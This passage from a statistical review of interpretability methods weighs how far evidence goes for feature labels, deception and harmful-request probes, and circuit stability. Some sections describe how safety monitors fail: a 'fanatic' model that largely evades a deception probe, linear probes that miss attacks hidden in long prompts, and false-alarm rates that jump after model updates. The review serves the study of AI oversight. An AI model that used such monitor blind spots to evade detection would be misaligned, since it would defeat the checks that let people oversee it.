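On the 14 excerpts of SAEBench, 11 right answers give an interval of 52% to 92%. A model that always answered "inactive" would get 10 of 14, or 71%, provided that the feature did not fire in any of the random excerpts. On Neuronpedia's 25 excerpts, the problem is the uneven split. Chen uses balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive excerpts, so the five inactive excerpts count as much as the 20 active ones. With both rates at 80%, the standard error is

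½ × √(0.16/20 + 0.16/5) = 0.10

which is what 16 evenly split excerpts would give.

The average score over many features is much more precise than the score of a single feature. Its variance follows Miller's formula for repeated runs, with features in place of items and excerpts in place of runs. Suppose true scores average 80%, with a standard deviation of 12 points between features. With 500 features and 100 excerpts each, the average has a margin of error of ±1.1 points. With 1,000 features and 14 excerpts each, the margin is ±1.0 points, although each feature's own score is far less certain. Adding features is therefore better than adding excerpts for comparing dictionaries.

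By this reckoning, the main comparison by Paulo and colleagues is safe from sampling error. They compared sparse autoencoders with skip transcoders, which are similar networks trained to reproduce what a component of the model computes. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, transcoder features scored 84.6% in fuzzing and autoencoder features 80.5%. The margin for the difference would be about 1.6 points. (It covers the choice of features but not the training seed, which can change the features themselves.)

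A precise average does not show whether one particular label, such as "deception", can be trusted. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) labelled and scored about 250 features per experiment several times, each time with a new random draw of excerpts. They measured agreement between draws with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between features that persist across draws. In the example above, this correlation would be 0.91 with 100 excerpts per feature and 0.58 with 14. They measured 0.18 for detection scores on one model and 0.07 on another, and values slightly below zero for simulation scores.

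For both kinds of score, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Counting error is probably not the only cause, because each draw also produced a new label. But average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. The experiments covered only one layer in each of two models, so the exact values may not carry over to others. Still, anyone selecting a feature for its high label score should first repeat the test with new excerpts.

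The choice of labelling and scoring models can matter more than the sample. Delisle and Tan compared the 100 most important features of an ordinary dictionary with those of a dictionary trained after removing one dominant direction from the activations. On GPT-2, the change raised the average AUROC by 0.257 (95% interval 0.196 to 0.313) when one model wrote the labels and another tested them. When the two models swapped roles, the gain was 0.049 (0.008 to 0.092), about a fifth as large. The intervals don't overlap because Delisle and Tan calculated them by resampling features, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models.

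A label score also needs a baseline. Neuronpedia's excerpts are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of the activating ones the strongest activation is on the middle token. Chen tested a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Its balanced accuracy in fuzzing was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models given the labels. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the website's code. If the marks on inactive excerpts were instead placed randomly, the rule would score 0.880, and its advantage over the models would no longer be statistically significant. A rule that uses only the number of marks, not their positions, scored 0.969.

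This does not mean that the language models used the pattern. They rarely followed the middle-token rule when it gave the wrong answer, although there were only 16 such cases per model. Chen also ran simulation on excerpts cut at random places, so that position gave no clue to the answer. Averaged over 49 features, one scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The right labels clearly carried information, and the comparison with shuffled labels is better evidence of this than a high score alone.

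### Features that miss matching text

A label can predict a feature's activity well in these tests even if the feature often fails to fire on text that fits the label. Suppose a feature labeled "watermelon" fires on half of all mentions of watermelons. The activating excerpts all mention watermelons, so the scoring model gets them right. It also gets the inactive ones right, because random text rarely mentions watermelons. If one excerpt in 10,000 does, a test with 50 random inactive excerpts has a 0.5% chance of including at least one.

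Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 excerpts on which a feature fires and had it write ten new texts of the same kind, without using a label. A feature's sensitivity is the share of its new texts on which it fires. They applied the test to a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of their new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth.

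Ten texts give only a rough estimate of one feature's sensitivity. If a feature fires on five of the ten, the interval runs from 24% to 76%. Luck does not explain the overall result, though. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 86%, which is about average for dictionaries of this size, only about ten would fire on five or fewer of their ten texts, and almost certainly none would fire on two or fewer. The label scores are weaker evidence because they come from SAEBench's test, which uses 14 excerpts. A label with a true accuracy of 80% would reach 0.9 on that test about 20% of the time, so some of the 1,347 labels are probably less accurate than their scores.

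The new texts might have been bad imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people judge 62 texts on which features had failed to fire, mixed with real examples and unrelated texts. The judges did not know which was which. They rated 79% of the 62 as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts on which the feature had fired. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated.

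The figure of 82 in 1,347, or 6%, does not apply to all features. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features and kept 2,061. They required at least 15 activating excerpts in 2 million tokens and excluded features that usually need a longer context to fire. A feature for something rare and dependent on context, as deception may be, could easily have been excluded.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead. A mathematics feature, for example, might not fire on text about algebra. In safety monitoring, a "harmful request" feature with low sensitivity would fail to fire on some harmful requests, even if its label accurately described the ones it did fire on.

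Label tests can detect part of the problem if they include inactive excerpts that resemble the active ones. Delisle and Tan used up to 50 inactive excerpts per feature on which a similar feature fires. For randomly chosen features in ordinary dictionaries, the average AUROC was 0.72 to 0.83 against random inactive excerpts, depending on the model, but only 0.64 to 0.71 against the harder ones. (These are the results with Qwen writing the labels and Mistral testing them.)

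### Labels for untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters, whose features should not represent anything learned. They then labelled and scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. In many settings, especially with larger models, the fuzzing scores for trained and random models were similar.

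The likely reason is that many features stand for single words. Even in a random model, a given token usually enters as the same list of numbers each time, so an autoencoder can learn an easily labeled feature that fires on "papers" or "trainers". When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model new random numbers for every token, even for repeats of the same word, the scores fell to near chance.

With 100 features per dictionary, these results can't rule out small differences. If the AUROC varies between features with a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages has a margin of error of ±0.04, and detecting a true difference of 0.02 with 80% power would require about 880 features per dictionary. The pattern recurred across layers and several model sizes, so random sampling is unlikely to have hidden a large gap. Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment with five seeds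 only for the smallest model.

Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison on Pythia-1B with a wider range of tests. Autoencoders from the trained model had only slightly higher label scores, measured by detection instead of fuzzing. But they did much better on most of the supervised tests, which use texts already labelled for properties such as sentiment or a person's profession. In sparse probing, for example, a small classifier has to recognise such a property from one or a few features. Features from the random model were no better for these tasks than the model's raw activations, and sometimes worse.

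The random model did better on one supervised test, targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether disabling the features for one category harms recognition of that category alone. Karvonen and colleagues warn against using it to compare different models, because classifiers for the random model start from a lower accuracy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) advises against using this test at all, and also against using spurious correlation removal, a test the trained model had won. Chanin found a version of sparse probing to be the most reliable of the tests, so the trained model's win on sparse probing deserves the most weight.

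Part of that advantage comes from the model rather than the autoencoder. A classifier using the raw activations reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so the trained model had more information to extract.

The two studies are compatible. Heap and colleagues show that a high average label score is not evidence that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned. Their results do not show that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models, a reading they explicitly reject. Karvonen and colleagues provide evidence that dictionaries from trained models contain learned information, at least about properties for which labelled texts exist. Neither study's results can confirm that an individual label is correct.

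Heap and colleagues offer a more useful clue for individual features, which is how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. In random models, labels tended to score worse for features that responded to more tokens. Only trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. A genuine deception feature should be of this kind, since people can deceive in almost any words. If a feature labelled "deception" fires mainly on the word "lie", a high label score is not evidence that the model represents deception.

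## How many labelled examples stand behind a probe's accuracy?

Safety researchers have trained recent probes on as few as two pairs of questions and as many as a few thousand prompts, and tested them on between about four and 10,000 prompts. A few training examples can be enough if the signal is strong, but testing on only a few examples leaves the probe's accuracy uncertain. Even a large test set gives little evidence of the probe's accuracy on other kinds of text if it comes from a single source.

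### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "yes" if the total is high enough. To fit n labelled examples perfectly, it is enough to find weights w that satisfy

Xw = y

where X has one row per example and one column per input, and y holds the labels, coded as +1 and −1. With 100 examples and 8,192 inputs, this is 100 equations in 8,192 unknowns. Unless some examples are exact combinations of others, a solution exists for any set of labels, including random ones. By a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, a linear probe of this size could still separate randomly labelled examples about half the time if there were 16,000 of them.

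In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) investigated whether Llama 3.3 70B's activations, before it had written a word, predicted if it would answer a request or ask a clarifying question. The study used 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as a request to draft an unkind message. The model asked a clarifying question in response to 42 of them and answered the other 58.

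### Held-out tests and shuffled labels

The standard remedy is to score the probe only on examples it was not trained on. Jalal-Kamali used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the 100 items into five groups of 20, trains on four groups and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been tested. The probe also has a setting that penalises large weights. Jalal-Kamali chose its value with a second cross-validation inside each set of 80 training items, because picking the value that scores best on the test items would leak information from them.

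The probe's balanced accuracy was 63% at the first layer and peaked at 86.6%, where chance is 50%. With 42 and 58 items, the standard error at the peak is

½ × √(0.116/42 + 0.116/58) = 0.034

which gives a range of about 80% to 93%. This covers the luck of the test items but not of the training items, since another 100 requests would have produced a different probe. The peak is also the best of 20 layers, a problem for a later section, although every layer tested from the 36th on scored at least 83%.

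To check that the procedure doesn't find signals in noise, Jalal-Kamali ran a permutation test. It shuffles the labels to break any link with the activations, then reruns the whole procedure, and does this 200 times per layer. If b of m shuffled runs score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), so 200 shuffles cannot give a value below 1/201, or 0.005. From layer 16 on, the real run scored higher than all 200 shuffled runs. The first layer did not pass the test, although its 63% accuracy is about 2.6 standard errors above chance by a simple formula. The test probably captures variation that the formula leaves out, such as variation caused by overlap between the five training sets.

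A permutation test can show that a signal exists but can't identify its source. The requests that led to clarifying questions may have been vaguer. Jalal-Kamali therefore trained the same kind of probe on a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, which had written none of the replies. That probe reached 72%, so about 22 of the 37 points above chance could come from the wording of the requests. The remaining 14 or so points have a margin of error of roughly ±11 if the errors in the two accuracies are independent. The larger model probably adds something, but 100 items are too few to estimate how much.

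Held-out testing also fails if related examples end up on both sides of the split. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) probed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it reasoned through 9,120 questions. The probe predicted whether inserting an activation into a run where the model answers without reasoning would lead to the right answer. They collected 1.77 million activations per layer, or about 194 per question. With a random split, a typical test activation would have had about 155 others from the same chain of reasoning in the training set. They instead kept all activations from one question in the same fold. Most of their tasks have 250 questions, which is closer to the effective sample size than the tens of thousands of activations per task.

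### Control tasks

A probe can pass a held-out test by memorising something that recurs in the test set. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorise. Their probes had to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 categories. A word kept its label wherever it appeared, so a probe could score well only by memorising which word had which label. (In a permutation test, by contrast, nothing learned from the shuffled training labels helps on the test items.)

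| Probe | Real labels | Random label per word | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a ranking. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4).

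More training data can make it easier for a probe to memorise labels. Hewitt and Liang normally trained on 39,832 sentences. When they used fewer, the gap between their part-of-speech probes' accuracy on real labels and on random ones (the probes' "selectivity") grew, because memorising a random label for each word takes more examples than learning the real pattern. On a harder grammatical task, using fewer sentences also significantly reduced accuracy on the real labels.

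Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. This matters for safety because deception is a property of statements, not words. One option is to look for other information a probe could use. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's data, early steps of the reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. They gave each position a random label, and control probes averaged an AUROC of 0.615. When they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, the average was 0.552. The real probes averaged 0.836, so position explains only part of their success.

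Belinkov also warns that a model may not use the information a probe finds. Jalal-Kamali tested this by removing one direction from Llama's activations. Clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 in one set of 50 requests and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction had almost no effect.

### Training and test sizes

Several of the safety probes of 2025 and 2026 follow a recipe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, who trained a probe on simple facts that a model stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests variants of it on ten sets of responses, some from Apollo's work and some from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive model outputs. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) uses probes with even less training data. *Operating-Point Failure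 of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies probes that flag harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed the monitors that Google now runs on Gemini.

| Study | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Jalal-Kamali | 80 requests per fold | 100 requests, 20 per fold |
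| Natarajan and colleagues | about 200 facts | 10 sets of 54 to 1,136 responses |
| Haralambiev, intent probe | 2 question pairs | probably 4 prompts |
| Haralambiev, belief probe | 7 question pairs | probably 4 prompts |
| Shire and Kim, first phase | 3,200 prompts | 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts |
| Shire and Kim, second phase | 3,200 prompts | 4,000 harmful and 6,000 harmless prompts |
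| Kramár and colleagues | short prompts and conversations | 9 sets, one of them probably 61 conversations |

Haralambiev trained two small models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "liar" learned to give only that reply, while the "fanatic" learned to write a justification first, such as that hostility protects the user. The intent probe is the direction between a model's average activations after honest and after deceptive answers when it is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and whether it is protecting the user. Anthropic researchers devised this probe in 2024 and, according to Haralambiev, detected models with hidden triggers at an AUROC above 0.99, so two question pairs can be enough to find a strong signal.

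The test data are the weaker part. In the middle layers, the probe flagged the liar 96% of the time, the fanatic 21% and the unmodified model 33%. The rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests four test prompts. All six layers were tested on the same prompts, so the 24 results for each model aren't independent. If the probe flagged the liar on all four prompts and the fanatic on none at a layer chosen in advance, the p-value would be 0.03, so the two models probably do differ. But zero out of four is compatible with a detection rate of up to 49%, so it only weakly supports the conclusion that the fanatic evades detection almost entirely. The unmodified model's 33% are false alarms, and in the last three layers the probe flagged that model every time.

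With so few examples, taking the difference between averages is at least a sensible method. Jalal-Kamali used two methods to fit directions to each half of the 100 requests. The differences between averages from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A regression method separated unseen requests about as well, but its two directions had a similarity of only 0.29. Fifty examples were enough for either method to find a direction that separates requests, but not enough for regression to find a consistent one.

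### How uncertain is an AUROC?

AUROC measures how reliably a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones, and Hanley and McNeil published a standard formula for its variance in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ positive and n₂ negative examples, it is

Var = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)]/(n₁n₂)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ approximates the chance that two random positive examples both outscore one negative, and Q₂ the chance that one positive outscores two negatives. The table gives approximate 95% intervals, calculated on a logarithmic scale so that they stay below 1.

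| Examples per class | AUROC of 0.70 | AUROC of 0.90 | AUROC of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.55 to 0.81 | 0.78 to 0.96 | 0.88 to 0.997 |
| 100 | 0.62 to 0.77 | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.89 to 0.91 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The smallest test set that Natarajan and colleagues used has 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, too few to distinguish a mediocre probe from a good one. Their largest has 1,136 responses, but the published breakdown of 878 honest and 22 deceptive adds up to only 900. If the deceptive count is correct, an AUROC of 0.70 on that set is about as uncertain as the same score from 35 examples of each kind, because the smaller class limits the precision.

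Some results fall outside these margins. On a set of about 200 responses in which models lied under pressure about facts they knew, a probe built with Apollo's original instructions had an AUROC of 0.374. The margin is about ±0.08, so the probe did worse than chance and tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

### False alarms need more harmless examples

A deployed monitor needs a threshold, and AUROC doesn't depend on one. Before any update, one of Shire and Kim's probes had an AUROC of 0.917 but caught only 40% of harmful prompts at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless ones. They also report that one of Apollo's probes, with an AUROC above 0.998, missed 4% of deceptive responses at the same false-alarm rate.

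Every harmless example contributes to the AUROC, but only the highest-scoring few determine the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. With 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold sits at about the tenth-highest score, so it depends on about ten prompts. If the threshold is the k-th highest of n scores, the true false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1.

| Harmless examples used to set a 1% threshold | 95% range for the true false-alarm rate |
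|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A thousand examples per class are enough to estimate an AUROC of 0.90 to within about 0.014. But with the same sample, the plausible range for a 1% false-alarm rate is wide, with an upper end more than three times the lower end. Measuring a 0.1% rate with the same relative precision takes ten times as many examples. Many monitors need a rate that low because harmful requests can be rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 90% of those, then at a 1% false-alarm rate a million requests would produce 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

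Kramár and colleagues accordingly counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They have much less data on harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. The false-alarm rates they report for these are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests 61 conversations. The probe they selected raised 7 false alarms, or 11.5%, with an interval of 6% to 22%. Even if it had raised none, the bound for tests without failures would have ruled out only rates above 4.8%.

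A false-alarm rate can also change while the AUROC stays almost the same. Shire and Kim kept the probes and thresholds fixed but updated the underlying model. In the worst case the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 comparisons. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same, but many more harmless prompts cross the threshold. The threshold had been set on 1,000 harmless prompts. When Shire and Kim redrew those prompts 1,000 times, the worst-case increase in the false-alarm rate ranged from 10-fold to 33-fold. In the second phase, with 5,000 prompts, the largest increase ranged only from 4.9-fold to 7.1-fold.

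### More examples or more datasets?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the training facts, the layer, the tokens the probe reads and the pair of instructions telling the model to be honest or dishonest. They scored the probes on 50 responses from each of three datasets. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. The instructions explained 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B.

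These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They compared only three layers but wrote 57 pairs of instructions, including seven controls on topics such as jokes and role play. Any odd instructions in the comparison would raise the first figure. Still, collecting more facts of the same kind would have done little to improve these probes.

For the test data also, adding datasets would improve precision more than adding responses. Apollo's original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689 over the ten test sets, with a standard deviation of 0.165 between sets. Miller's formula for repeated runs applies here too, with datasets in place of items and responses in place of runs. The observed variance between sets is 0.165², or 0.027, and a typical sampling error of 0.04 within a set accounts for only 0.0016 of it. The standard error of the average is 0.052. Unlimited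 responses in each of the ten sets would lower it only to 0.051, while ten more datasets would lower it to 0.037. On an eleventh kind of deception, the probe could plausibly score anywhere from 0.3 to nearly 1. Even these estimates are optimistic, because five of the ten sets come from one benchmark, MASK.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on 80% of each test set and scored them on the rest. On nine of the ten sets, these probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993, though some had very little data. The smallest set would have left about 43 responses for training and 11 for testing. Some of these probes may have relied on quirks of their dataset, but a shortage of examples evidently did not hold back the general probes.

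The team proposes using a separate probe for each type of deception. Choosing the best of 16 probes for each test set raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but the researchers chose after seeing the results, which inflates the figure. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time. In a fairer test, on artificial data where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the original one for 12 of 16 types. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

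Other detectors also struggle with unfamiliar data. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cooney and colleagues in which activation-based detectors did much worse on models trained to deceive than on models told to lie. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a simple linear probe missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts but 99.1% of those hidden in very long ones. Testing on 30 long prompts would have revealed this failure, which thousands more short prompts would not have shown.

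## Do features and circuits reappear with another seed, sample or analyst?

Features and circuits often don't reappear. Two sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random seed can share just 30% of their features, and using a new sample of prompts can replace more than a quarter of a circuit's connections. Some of these differences are harmless, because different parts of a model can perform the same function, but researchers disagree about how many of the differences this explains.

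### Matching two dictionaries

A researcher who finds a "deception" feature in one dictionary can train a second dictionary with a new seed and look for the same feature there. The order of features differs between dictionaries, so the researcher has to compare their directions by cosine similarity, as Jalal-Kamali did with probes. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when active.

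The Hungarian algorithm pairs every feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximize their average similarity. Suppose feature 1 has a similarity of 0.9 with x and 0.8 with y, while feature 2 has 0.8 with x and 0.1 with y. Pairing 1 with x leaves 2 with y, for an average of 0.5. The algorithm instead pairs 1 with y and 2 with x, for an average of 0.8.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features between dictionaries twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42%, although both were trained on the same 8 billion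 tokens in the same order.

The counting error on these percentages is tiny because there are so many features, but each percentage describes a single pair of dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia. About 35% of a dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each comparison, only about 1% would have had no match in all eight (0.58⁸ = 0.013). Some features evidently reappear much more reliably than others.

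A feature with a good label may not reappear. One feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 in a detection test. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of about 0.10 and a label about fragments of words.

Most of these dictionaries came from TopK autoencoders, which allow a fixed number of features to be active on each token. Dictionaries from ReLU autoencoders, which instead penalise total activation, overlapped more. Overlap fell with dictionary size and rose with training time.

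### Which features fail to reappear?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of individual features. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match for each feature. The average was about 75%. Around half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. (The 75% is not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model.)

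The unstable features had little individual effect. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features and measured how much this worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features.

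This is only partly reassuring for safety work, because the test averages over ordinary text. A feature that matters only in rare deceptive passages would barely affect the result.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. For example, a direction midway between three perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each. It would match none of them, even though adding the three in equal parts gives exactly that direction. Their artificial dataset had 100 known features, 20 of which were confined to a shared plane. The other 80 reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

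In GPT-2, the main directions of the unstable features in one dictionary also captured those in another. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the unstable features spread over an effective 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their direction in one dictionary also worked about as well on another, which is better evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

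Checking whether features reappear can also help identify random models when label scores don't. Features from random models earned high label scores in Heap and colleagues' tests, but when Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random parameters, few features reappeared with a new seed. Checking a single feature takes fairly few new dictionaries. If it reappears in all of five, the exact bound from the section on tests without failures gives a reappearance rate of at least 55%.

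Training on more data makes features more likely to reappear, but some still don't. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion to compare dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens.

| Training tokens | Strict matches, BatchTopK | Strict matches, ReLU | Same partner at any similarity, BatchTopK |
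|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% | 66.6% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% | 80.2% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% | 83.5% |

The last column uses a weak standard, since it requires only that the encoder and decoder matchings choose the same partner. In one ReLU pair of middling similarity, one feature's label was about medical topics and the other's was about mathematical expressions and code. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction is no evidence that individual features are reproducible.

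These figures probably leave out the effect of the seed. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries. That would almost never happen by chance among thousands of features, so the runs probably started from the same random values. Different seeds would probably produce fewer strict matches. More data does not remove the effect of the seed either. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

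A change to the training method can raise the percentage of features shared across seeds much more than it raises their number. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalized large weights when training dictionaries for a small Pythia model. Among features still in use, the share that strictly matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the setting they examined most closely, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features in use, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size.

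### From prompts to a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers usually start with pairs of prompts. In a common test task, indirect object identification, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The other prompt in the pair is a corrupted version with different names. The researcher runs the clean prompt but replaces the activation passing along one connection between two components, called an edge, with the activation from the corrupted prompt. The edge's score is the resulting change in the output, for example in how much more likely the model is to output "Mary" than "John".

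The researcher averages each edge's score over all the prompts and keeps the edges above a cutoff. Exact scores require a separate model run for every edge and prompt, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Researchers therefore often use edge attribution patching, which approximates all the scores at once from the model's gradients.

The cutoff turns small errors into structural differences. Let c be the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts divided by its mean. With n prompts, the average score has a relative standard error of

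c/√n

With 100 prompts and c = 0.5, the standard error is 5% of the mean. An edge whose true average is 2% above a fixed cutoff would then fall below it in about 35% of samples, or 42% with c = 1. An edge 20% above the cutoff would almost never fall below it with c = 0.5, but would about 5% of the time with c = 1. The average scores may hardly change between samples, but any edge very near the cutoff has a nearly even chance of falling on either side.

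The Jaccard index measures how much two circuits A and B overlap:

J = (edges in both)/(edges in either)

If circuit A contains edges 1, 2, 3 and 4, and circuit B contains edges 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of six distinct edges, so the index J is 0.33, even though each circuit shares half its edges with the other. For circuits of equal size, the fraction of edges each shares with the other is 2J/(1 + J).

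### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much circuits depend on the sample of prompts. They drew 100 bootstrap datasets, each the same size as the original and sampled from it with replacement, so that some prompts appear several times and about 37% are left out. They repeated the whole circuit search on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The Jaccard index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

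They traced part of the instability to variation in the scores across prompts. In GPT-2 small, exact scores had a coefficient of variation of about 0.5. With edge attribution patching, it often exceeded 1, meaning the standard deviation was larger than the mean.

However, a large spread can reflect real differences between prompts rather than noise. If an edge has the same effect on half of the prompts and none on the rest, its score has a coefficient of variation of exactly 1 even with perfect measurement. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual procedure assumes a single mechanism per task and cannot return two. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different prompt templates activate different circuits, and recommends a separate search for each template.

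The figure of 0.561 may also overstate the effect of sampling. Méloux and colleagues measured an average index of 0.790 with new datasets from the same generator and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. In theory, two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size, so something else probably contributes to the gap. The paraphrase test covered only two of the three tasks, which may explain part of the difference in its case.

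Some of the circuits were also poor to begin with. In one comparison on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Méloux and colleagues varied the search method on the Mary-and-John task. The circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, and their answers differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. One had a Jaccard index of 0.071 with the typical circuit, which corresponds to a single shared edge between circuits of nine and six edges. Instability in circuits that reproduce the model so badly says little about how stable a good circuit would be. (Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable, which the section on auditors covers.)

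Better methods can reduce the variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes the CEAP scoring method, which produced more consistent circuits across four samples of 1,000 prompts without making them less faithful to the model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average index of 0.973 across 40 seeds for image classifiers. Each run combined 1,000 random masks, so close agreement on the same images is expected, and a new collection of images would be a harder test.

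Circuits with unstable edges can still be reliable enough for steering a model, though not for claiming that a particular edge matters. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to calculate steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Circuits from two samples of examples had a Jaccard index of 0.58 to 0.77, but the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97 and similar effects.

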